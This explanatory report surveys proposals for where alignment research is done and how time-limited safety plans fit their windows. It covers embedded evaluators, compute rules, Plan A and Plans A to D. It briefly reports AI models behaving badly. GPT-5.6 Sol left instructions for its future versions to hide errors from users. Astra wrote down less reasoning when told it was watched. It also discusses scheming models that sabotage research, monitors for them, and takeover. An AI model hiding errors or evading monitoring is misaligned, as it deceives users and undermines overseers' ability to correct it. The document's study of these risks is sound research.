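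Some nonprofits get more access by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. A METR employee who ran the exercise described its limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Each question to the companies had to be clearly connected to misalignment, so METR could not just ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the employee compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. When its members were free to talk to other experts, they heard many points they had not considered.

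Government institutes can keep dangerous findings classified, and lawmakers can require companies to give the institutes access. The institutes have nothing to sell, but they answer to politicians. Staff at the American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may not feel free to confirm warnings that the president has called a hoax. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They want it to place staff inside the companies and help pay for the compute that the companies' alignment teams use, so the government would support alignment research more than do it.

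The remaining option is a single project. AI Futures Project uses "CERN for AI" to mean an international project that would develop frontier AI while regulation kept all other projects well behind. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund. The project's alignment researchers would have the best models and no commercial rivals. But Daniel Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, warns against locking up the best AI in one institution, because whoever controlled it would have huge power over everyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a national version under the US government. It recommends that the project keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay free to abandon rapid development if it isn't. That freedom might be hard to preserve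 in an organisation that exists to build such systems, especially if its government thinks it is racing China.

| | Access to frontier models | Compute | Commercial pressure | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Full, including unreleased models | Plenty, but products compete for it | Strong | Hides methods from other researchers, but probably not from spies |
| Nonprofits and universities | Mostly released models, with more by invitation | Little, unless donors or companies provide it | Weak, though companies control their access | Little; they usually publish |
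| Government institutes | By agreement or by law | Little so far | None directly, but political pressure | Can classify findings |
| One international project | Full | Plenty | Little, but political pressure | Possible, at the price of concentrated power |

The most detailed proposals of 2026 would mostly leave researchers where they are and try to supply what they lack, rather than move the whole field into a new institution.

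### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have begun to give outsiders inside access. Since October, six METR employees have had offices, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic, with access broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals.

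METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need it.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. They will look at whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether difficult tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions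 to hide errors from users.

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, and can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

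The evaluators do alignment research in the sense that they check whether a model pursues its intended goals, but most of them are checking a company's work rather than looking for better ways to train its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while the research group Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire comes closest to working on better training methods. Its interpretability researchers will analyse and debug models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what they find.

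Even if evaluators only check a company's work, they may be more useful than their small number suggests. Now that AI agents can correct many known failures, finding new ones is becoming the scarce part of the work. People who can read a company's training records are well placed to find them, but few others learn what they discover. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic's staff could start correcting a newly found failure at once, while everyone outside would have to wait for the published report.

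### Four rules for American companies

Evaluators give outsiders information about frontier models, but they don't move any compute to alignment research. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. Three of them limit how the companies use compute or AI for research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would enforce the rules. Each rule would leave alignment researchers with a different amount of compute and AI help.

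The simplest option is a pause in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. They could leave chips idle but couldn't train frontier models. The rule needs almost no preparation, though companies could stockpile training data for later. Taken literally, it would stop the companies' own alignment experiments. Researchers elsewhere could still pay to use the models but couldn't retrain them or inspect their internals. AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety during the pause, but expects this to complicate enforcement. It treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

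Its next proposal would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The company could meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might now use half of them for research and give 6% of that half to safety. Under the proposal, its safety research would go from 3,000 chips to 25,000, and its capability research from 47,000 to 5,000. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips would, so the effective cut in capability research would be smaller.

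Companies could try to get around the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their models. To prevent this, they would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. If companies donated much of the compute reserved for safety, nonprofits might for a while have too few people to use it all.

As an alternative to the minimums, AI Futures Project suggests a lag of at least nine months between when a model finishes training and when companies can use it for AI research. The public would probably get new models before those models helped build their successors, and it would take longer for AI to become able to sabotage research or align the next model to itself. The rule would have the largest effect if AI research sped up dramatically, so people who doubt this will happen would have less reason to object.

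Alignment researchers could lose access to their best AI assistants under this rule. In August 2026, Anthropic would have had to use models that finished training by November 2025. Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by that August, but almost none as late as February. Some of the rise may be due to staff learning to delegate, but a nine-month lag would clearly have deprived them of a lot of help. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, unless the exemption made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

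The last rule limits risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the company would have to keep the average of their estimates below a cap, such as 1% a month. In AI Futures Project's example, the assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the rule could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%.

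That calculation works only if takeoff still lasts 18 months. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the government would have to lower the cap as takeoff slowed. Even 1% is far higher than other industries accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of the four if the government can run it competently, partly because fixed shares of compute gain most of their time early in takeoff. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a model it caught sabotaging research, or by choosing a less efficient design that people can understand. But the cap depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for lower risk estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

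AI Futures Project admits that the cap has a more specific weakness for alignment research. A company can keep this month's risk low through monitoring and containment without funding the long-term research that would make superintelligence safe. A minimum share of compute supports that research directly, so it seems the better rule if the delay is mainly for alignment.

### Why companies would have to publish

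If a rule reserves compute for safety research, companies have an incentive to call their capability research safety research. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart, because the companies know far more about the work and most research contributes to both, as RLHF did. The proposed rule therefore has auditors check whether the company has published its code and results, which is easier. If a company used the safety share to invent a better training method, it would pay for all the compute and its competitors would get the method for free.

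The drawback is that the research may be less relevant. No company wants to publish the code and algorithms behind its best model, so its safety researchers may have to experiment on something simpler. A study of why models cheat could then miss a cause that lies in an unpublished training technique. More compute alone doesn't fix this, because researchers may learn less from running 25,000 chips on the wrong model than from running 3,000 on the right one.

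AI Futures Project's compromise is to start with a minimum of 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all the results and all the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any advance in capability was still published. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the arrangement was advancing safety without advancing capability too much.

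Publication may also discourage research that could make a company look bad. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which accompanies AI Futures Project's scenario about a US–China deal, warns that openness could encourage "safety theater", because a company that can't hide its results may avoid testing for misbehaviour. Outside researchers using donated compute would have less reason to avoid those tests.

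AI Futures Project also takes seriously a version in which companies would not have to publish the research. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company's own models could gain from it, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would let researchers work on the real frontier model, but auditors would have to make the judgement that compulsory publication was meant to make unnecessary.

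### Moving people as well as chips

A company could meet a minimum compute share for alignment research by having only a handful of people run very large experiments. Fist and colleagues' proposal from the same month covers researchers as well as chips. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that finds an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. Once AI passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and talent out of the dangerous research. Those resources would go either to spreading the benefits of existing AI or to making further automation safer, through safety research and stronger public defences.

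Fist and colleagues want CAISI to prepare guidelines for this now, though they don't argue that the time to do it has come. The guidelines would include how to divide resources between capability research and alignment, and how to reassign researchers without ruining the companies. They fear that without guidelines, governments may respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

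This would address the shortage of alignment researchers better than a rule about chips, especially if companies started retraining people before AI reached a threshold. But alignment might get very little of what the companies moved. Selling more AI services would satisfy the proposal and, unlike safety research, bring in money immediately. Unless the guidelines reserve something for safety, most companies would probably choose sales.

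### Plan A's research arrangements

AI Futures Project estimates that rules that applied only to American companies could buy about a year before China caught up. Plan A, the course its *AI 2040* scenario recommends, is meant to buy roughly a decade. The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there, below a shared capability ceiling that both governments would enforce and raise together. Each country would regulate its own companies, and companies in other countries could catch up.

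The *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates data centres that serve customers from those where companies train models and run experiments. Customers would keep their privacy, but almost everything in the research centres would be public, including code, experiments and training methods. The models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of the training data would stay inside. To make the weights hard to steal, the connection to the outside would carry only about one megabyte a second. Copying out a 10-terabyte model would take almost four months, even if nothing else used the connection.

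For alignment researchers, the biggest change is that anyone could buy compute in a research centre and have the same access to frontier development as the companies' own staff. A university group could run experiments on a frontier model while it was still in training. Where people worked would matter much less, but wealthy companies would keep some advantage because researchers would have to pay for compute and bid against others for use of the slow connection.

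In the scenario, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts in virtually every field. It stays there for several years, and the governments can extend the stay indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. 80,000 Hours sets out what researchers would do during this period:

1. They contain AI systems they don't yet trust, using independently trained systems to watch one another and hostile testers to look for weaknesses.
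2. They use interpretability, better data and new training methods to make expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee this in every situation.
3. They put huge numbers of those systems to work on alignment research.
4. With that help, they develop AI that people can understand more reliably, or even prove safe.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly solve it in a few years. He doubts that a few months would be enough, because a misaligned AI may hide its intentions until it no longer needs to, and developers may have to stop and retrain with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence. The scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20%.

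### Whether openness would spread dangerous methods

Companies, governments and criminals outside the deal could also read the published research. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that somebody might publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The reader wanted governments to treat advanced AI research like nuclear weapons research, sharing it only with people who have security clearance and prosecuting anyone who leaks it. The reader added that this secrecy would slow the field, because past AI researchers made progress largely by sharing their discoveries.

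Other readers commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that people could use newly published techniques to strengthen models whose weights are already public, and that nobody could take the information back if openness turned out to be a mistake.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that openness would leak methods but argues that secrecy would leak many of them too. It gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would escape under three arrangements that still allow new models.

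| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside a secured site, plus readers of censored reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on the site and can't communicate out | About 14% |

Nearly half would escape from a filtered site, mainly because researchers go home and remember what they learned. Preventing that would mean confining the researchers, and outsiders would then have to trust the auditors confined with them. A "CERN for AI" would face the same choice if it wanted to keep its methods secret.

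The authors are more worried about bad regulation than about secret AI projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the experts best placed to advise a regulator work for the companies it regulates. Public evidence lets independent researchers look for mistakes in a company's argument that its next model is safe. One author told the reader who wanted secrecy that restricting what researchers can say would damage this scrutiny, but was open to stricter limits if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant noted that secrecy would not make the deal stable, because if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret.

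The authors' main answer to leaks is to prevent the discovery of dangerous methods. They expect openness to help, because a company has less reason to develop a method that its rivals will get immediately. For example, each company now has reason to pursue models that reason in a form people can't read, in case a rival does, but under Plan A it would see a rival's serious attempt.

The claim that openness would slow algorithmic progress is the weakest part of their case. A company might still profit from using a method first, and many researchers are keener to work where they can publish. According to one participant in the discussion, an author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness. The same doubt applies to the published safety research in AI Futures Project's American proposal. If researchers are happy to give capability discoveries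 away, publication won't stop them from making those discoveries with compute reserved for safety.

Plan A therefore depends on regulators who can act on what they see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for offering no procedure to settle disputes about what to prohibit. It quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and start a frantic debate, because the method would be very valuable but would undermine pre-release safety tests.

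A reader of the announcement imagined a less encouraging version, in which an Indian company publishes too little detail about a training method that seems to make its model smarter. The American regulator's 200 employees are also handling complaints about a European model's bias against minorities and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, signs appear that models trained this way may be scheming, and the regulator takes another month to tell the president. The reader expected such a system to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and preferred to limit chips, which governments can count.

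## Alignment plans that depend on a window

Rules that applied only to American companies might give alignment researchers an extra year, while Plan A might give them ten. A research plan made for one of these timeframes could be useless in the other.

Every piece of research has a window, the period when it is possible and early enough to matter. Some windows are so wide that nobody needs to think about them. A mathematician trying to define honesty precisely, for example, can start today and finish at any point before superintelligence. A time-sensitive plan works only if its steps fall within a particular window. Anyone proposing such a plan has to say what must be true before the work can start, how long it will take, and what event would make it too late.

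Suppose a company wants an AI model to search its training code for sabotage. The search takes four months and can start once a model is good enough at finding sabotage. It must finish before the company has a stronger model whose sabotage the first one would miss. If the stronger model arrives three months after the first, the plan fails, even if every step would have worked with enough time.

### Deadlines, thresholds and leads

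Some plans can start now but have a deadline. A company that wants to stop a hostile state from stealing its models has to finish its defences before it trains a model worth stealing. Any delay in AI development before then gives the company more time to finish them.

Other plans have to wait until AI reaches a certain level of ability. The main example is having AI systems do the hardest alignment research. A delay that also postpones these systems gives people more time to prepare for that research, but doesn't add to the time available for doing it.

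A plan can also depend on the leading company staying ahead, and a rival may catch up sooner than expected. If a law slowed every company to half speed, a three-month lead would become a six-month one. Such a plan therefore benefits from restrictions that apply to every company but is harmed by restrictions on the leader alone.

One plan can have all of these limits. A company might have to finish its security work by a certain date, wait for AI that can do research, and then finish that research before the company loses its lead.

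### Plans A to D

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will there is to reduce the risk and how much extra time that provides.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About ten years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
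| B | The US government | One to three years | A concentrated safety effort, using a lead the government has secured |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting what safety research they can from AI with little compute, and preparing a handoff that might be safe |

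Greenblatt also described a Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying and the best use of effort is to build political will. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, and the gap reflects more than the value of extra time. Governments that could agree on Plan A would probably also supervise AI companies more carefully, so the risk would be lower even if they gained only a year.

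He nevertheless concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. Nine months later he co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. The two positions are compatible, because the safest plan may also be one that most researchers can do little to bring about. But they lead to different research, since someone preparing for Plan C needs methods that will work within months, while someone preparing for Plan A can start on a problem that will take years.

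The scenario labels its plans with similar letters. In Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan B means sabotaging China, Plan C means spending some of the lead on safety, and Plan D means racing at full speed. Plan S is the indefinite halt. Even the people who wrote the scenario give Plan A only a 5 to 20% chance, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed.

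The authors are not counting on Plan C either, because they expect whoever wins the race to have only a small lead and don't expect the winner to slow down alone. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a talk to roughly a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at frontier companies. He asked for a show of hands on how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead.

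The audience's guess of a month is shorter than even the shortest version of Greenblatt's Plan C. The audience was not representative, but many of them would be in a position to know. Later that year, Anthropic delayed a single training run by at least six weeks, which was not much longer than they had guessed.

### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in more detail in the alignment roadmap that accompanies the scenario. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and is willing to make large sacrifices for safety, including slowing down for several months. They call the roadmap a rough draft and warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, because a company with so little time has to accept large risks.

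The first phase, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold. Until then, models are too weak to be a major danger by themselves or to transform safety research. It is hard to say how close the companies were to this point in late 2026. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work was going.

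If preparation runs late, the company will have AI workers that might be scheming before it can reliably monitor and restrict them. It might then base later decisions on research that one of them sabotaged.

In the next phase, the company keeps making its models more capable. It has to prevent untrustworthy models from doing serious harm and also get good safety research out of them, which can be difficult even when they are capable of it. Greenblatt and Larsen would use some of this AI labour to buy more time. For instance, AI could design better ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider having AI develop weapons that would extend a country's lead, though they acknowledge that misaligned AI might seize the weapons.

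If this phase runs late, the pause will begin with AI that could do alignment research in principle but isn't yet good at it. The company will spend the first part of the pause getting its AI assistants to do this research well.

The pause should normally start when AI is capable enough that it could take over people's work if it were also aligned. The company then stops raising general capability and uses most of its remaining lead to make the AI trustworthy and better at safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI help is most valuable at this point and that stronger models would add little, because people would have to hold them back to follow what they were doing.

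There are exceptions. A company with a large lead could pause earlier and still have enough time left for the main pause. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models, American companies could slow down early and lose almost none of their lead, since China would slow down too.

A company that misses the threshold for pausing and keeps improving its models may end up with AI that its safeguards can no longer contain. Unlike a late start to the other phases, a late pause doesn't use up the company's lead, because its rivals are still just as far behind.

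Handoff has to come before the lead is gone, because the AI systems will need time to align their own successors. If it comes too late, a less careful rival may catch up first. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to raise capability too fast and then keep people nominally in charge for too long. The handoff would then happen without anyone deciding on it, once people could no longer keep track of what the AI was doing.

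After the handoff, the AI systems have to stay ahead of rivals while keeping each new generation trustworthy, or find a way to hold rivals back. If they discover an alignment method that takes little extra time or effort, they can give it to everyone. If the method takes a lot, a rival in a hurry probably won't use it, and the AI systems would have to rely on regulation, an agreement or sabotage.

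In a hypothetical case, a company's six-month lead leaves little room for delay. The company reserves one month for the AI systems after handoff, which leaves five months for the pause, and the alignment work takes four. If the company needs an extra six weeks to get its AI assistants working properly, it has three and a half months left and runs out of time two weeks before the work is done. With a twelve-month lead, the same delay would hardly matter. The typical company that Kokotajlo's audience imagined would have only one month for the entire pause, so it would fail even without a delay.

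The roadmap includes alternatives for a company that thinks handing off to AI is too dangerous. It could stop improving its models, let rivals overtake it, and put everything into alignment research to give to whoever is ahead. Its time would then be limited by when someone else hands off to AI, rather than by the size of its lead. But Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that company heads would allow this, and the new leader might ignore the research. Another alternative is to emulate human brains, which they guess might take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget. That could conceivably fit Plan B, but it is almost hopeless in a window of a few months.

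### Why betting on one window is risky

The argument against relying on such plans is that nobody knows in advance how long a window will be, so a field that prepares for a single window will be badly prepared for most others. A window's length depends on what rivals have built in secret and on how fast AI improves. If the window is shorter than the planners assumed, the plan fails. Extra time may not save it, because that time may come at a stage when the plan can't use it. People preparing for a short window are also not doing slower research that would be far more valuable if the window turned out to be long.

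The table shows three invented research programmes. In all of them, the window opens today, and AI keeps improving under pacing and matches the best human researchers after three years.

| Programme | Six months | Two years | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: AI agents correct known failures. Can start today and takes five months | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
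| Expert AI: AI systems work on questions that are hard to check. Has to wait three years, then takes two | Not started | Not started | Finished, with five years to spare | Finished |
| Theory: people develop a new theory of alignment. Can start today and takes 12 years | Barely begun | One-sixth done | Two years short | Finished |

If the companies halted AI instead of pacing it, the expert AI programme would never start, even in the thirty-year window. The other two would be unaffected.

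In the table, repair finishes in every window, but its results may do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose the four windows have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%, from shortest to longest. Suppose also that finishing repair cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, finishing the expert AI programme cuts it by 20, and finishing the theory cuts it by 40. Expert AI has a 25% chance of being finished and the theory has a 5% chance, so the average reductions are 2 points for repair, 5 for expert AI and 2 for the theory. With different numbers, any of the three could have the largest average reduction, which is a reason to divide the effort among them rather than choose one.

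### Leaving safety to the endgame

Steven Byrnes made a related criticism in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), before anyone had written Plans A to D. He uses “endgame safety” to mean safety work that people leave until they are about to run, or are already running, AI that could irreversibly escape their control. He agrees that some work has to wait, because nobody can look for bugs in code that doesn't exist yet.

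He disagrees with people who conclude that the endgame should come sooner so that researchers can get on with this work. He says hurrying is equivalent to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years and waking them when the endgame begins. They would do the same work at the end but lose everything they could have done beforehand.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that today's researchers should leave the problem to their successors, who will know more. They will be in a great hurry, because someone less careful may be about to deploy similar AI. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't make everything go a hundred times faster. New ideas may take years to develop, and persuading other experts may take longer still. In Byrnes's view, evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance partly because some of their opponents died. Software tools take time to build and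 debug, and new staff take time to train.

Even a researcher who has a deceptive AI system to study may not know how to fix it. They might accidentally teach it to avoid getting caught, or discover too late to start again that the entire approach to building AI is wrong.

Some of this has held up well, especially the point about staff, since employers are already short of experienced alignment researchers. Byrnes also predicted that delay would be harder in the endgame, once many powerful people thought they could win a sprint. The evidence so far is mixed. Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown fits the prediction, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who did not sign the 2023 letter, were asking for limits by late 2026.

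The planners' best reply is that AI can do the thinking faster. If AI systems work 30 times as fast as people, ten years of work on new ideas might take four months. That helps only if they are good at this kind of research, and the agents that wrote papers on open-ended questions in 2026 were not. Faster AI also doesn't speed up the people who have to understand and accept the results. Plan A includes a more direct answer. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a defender of the scenario said that many people would have years to work with AI of roughly human ability.

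One of Byrnes's readers thought an early endgame might be better. In the reader's example, three companies have the best models and one of them, Anthropic, concentrates on safety, so about a third of automated research could be on safety. Two years later there are eight companies, and the share has fallen to an eighth. The reader knew that this relied on many assumptions. The assumption that Anthropic would concentrate on safety now looks badly wrong, because in July 2026 it was using only about 6% of its research compute for safety. If the leading safety-minded company uses that little, the early share would be small and there would be little reason to hurry for it.

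Another reader doubted that many people believed the argument about hurrying, and Byrnes admitted that his post was snarkier than usual. He did not object to people who want to do some safety work now and plan the rest for later, which is what Greenblatt and Larsen attempt with their preparation phase.

### A plan for a three-month delay

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought AI might replace the best researchers at a frontier company by 2027, and that nobody had published an adequate plan for it. He imagined a company that shared this view and would do whatever he suggested, as long as it didn't cause a delay of more than three months. He wanted to have a good answer ready for such a company, and invited other people to improve on his.

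Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would make no major breakthroughs in alignment. The company would have to make sure that the first AI able to speed up alignment research substantially was not successfully scheming. It would then use this AI largely for safety research, perhaps doing a century of human work in less than a year.

His list of essentials begins with keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to the real reasons for their actions. Monitors would watch the reasoning and the actions, and the company would develop safeguards that still worked if the reasoning became unreadable. It would also need better tests, a better understanding of scheming, and much stronger security. He compared these measures to fitting a car with brakes before considering airbags.

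Some of the security work might take years, so a company would have to begin before it seemed urgent. The plan therefore has an early deadline for starting this work, even though it also involves waiting for capable AI. If the company does no security work until it has an automated researcher, three months won't be enough to protect it.

Nearly two years of Hobbhahn's window have passed, and readable reasoning already looks less dependable as a safeguard. OpenAI's model Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers said someone was reading it. A plan that relied on reading this reasoning would have to switch to its backup, which someone would need to have built by then.

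A reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments won't react in time, and so leaves out any work that might make them react. This draws effort away from lengthening the window, because someone who accepts three months as fixed will spend their time fitting research into it when they might have helped to get a year. Hobbhahn said he would love to see a similar plan that relies mainly on government action. Amodei's proposed law and the AI Futures Project's rules have since filled part of that gap, but no government had adopted them by early December 2026.

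### Too many conditions

A plan with many steps can also fail because each step depends on something that may not be true. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this criticism of Google DeepMind's plan, which Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls it the best plan from any frontier company known to its author, and identifies eight conditions that it needs:

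1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. After a dangerous ability appears, there is still time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out the dangerous abilities that a model has.
5. The AI doing the alignment research is aligned, or people can notice that it isn't, or they can supervise it so well that its alignment doesn't matter.
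6. Google spends enough of its compute on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't already an existential threat.
8. Solving alignment doesn't require superintelligence.

If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all eight would hold 43% of the time. At 95% each, they would all hold 66% of the time. But the conditions are related. For instance, if AI improves steadily, people are more likely to have time to find safeguards. Multiplying the chances therefore probably underestimates the chance that all eight hold.

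The criticism also goes too far because a plan can still succeed when one of its conditions fails. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a monitor might still catch the model using it. Google's plan has some protection of this kind, since it aims to train models that don't pursue misaligned goals and also to limit the harm if one does. When a reader objected that a company could leave out one of the essentials on Hobbhahn's list and still succeed, Hobbhahn agreed that the company would be taking an unacceptable risk but that catastrophe wouldn't be certain.

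The proposed alternative is a plan with several actions that depend on different conditions. If three safeguards each had an independent 50% chance of working, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. The same post recommends that governments require companies to have separate plans for different speeds of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. This would directly address uncertainty about the window.

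Trying several approaches to alignment is harder in a short window. If three approaches take three months each, a company with 30 alignment researchers and only three months would have to pursue them at the same time, with ten people on each. AI systems that can do alignment research would ease this problem, though the company would still need people to check their work.

Several planners already call their proposals playbooks. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives a hypothetical developer goals and rules for dividing its resources among them, and warns that nobody could follow the plan exactly. Holden Karnofsky took a similar approach in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He thought that aligning AI of roughly human ability might be trivial or extremely hard, which is a good reason not to rely on one sequence of steps.

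In a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers expect to fail several times. They audit a model while training it, and if they find signs of misalignment, they return to an earlier point in training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and try to explain why alignment seems so hard. They don't need to get everything right the first time, but each attempt takes up part of the window. If retraining and auditing took six weeks, a three-month pause would allow two attempts, which is hardly enough to tell whether they keep failing in the same way.

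Larsen defends detailed plans on different grounds. He wrote for the AI Futures Project that most rival proposals are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which makes their difficulties hard to find, and that working through one future in detail exposes them. A detailed plan may therefore list many conditions because someone has looked for its difficulties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, favours building an off switch and then halting. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, their report implies that this strategy needs the fewest conditions. But one of those conditions is that the halt lasts, and agreements often collapsed in Larsen's war games. A footnote in the breadth-first post acknowledges that what matters is the chance that all the conditions hold together, however many there are.

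### The step beyond human level

Geoffrey Irving's doubts apply to almost every plan that ends with superintelligence. He told Reed that the leading companies all plan to train a model to have a good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this might work, but he expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes better than the people supervising it. All the companies' evidence comes from models still below human level in important ways.

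Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI. In 2018 or 2019, Amodei argued that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as its developers scaled it up. Irving is less confident of this, partly because of a model called Sparrow that his team trained at DeepMind around 2022. They had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. He grants that better models may carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably, but he doesn't think anyone should depend on that as much as the companies do.

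Some of the most important evidence a time-sensitive plan needs may not exist until the window has closed. A company could spend its whole pause studying AI of roughly human ability, find nothing wrong, and still not know how the next generation would behave.

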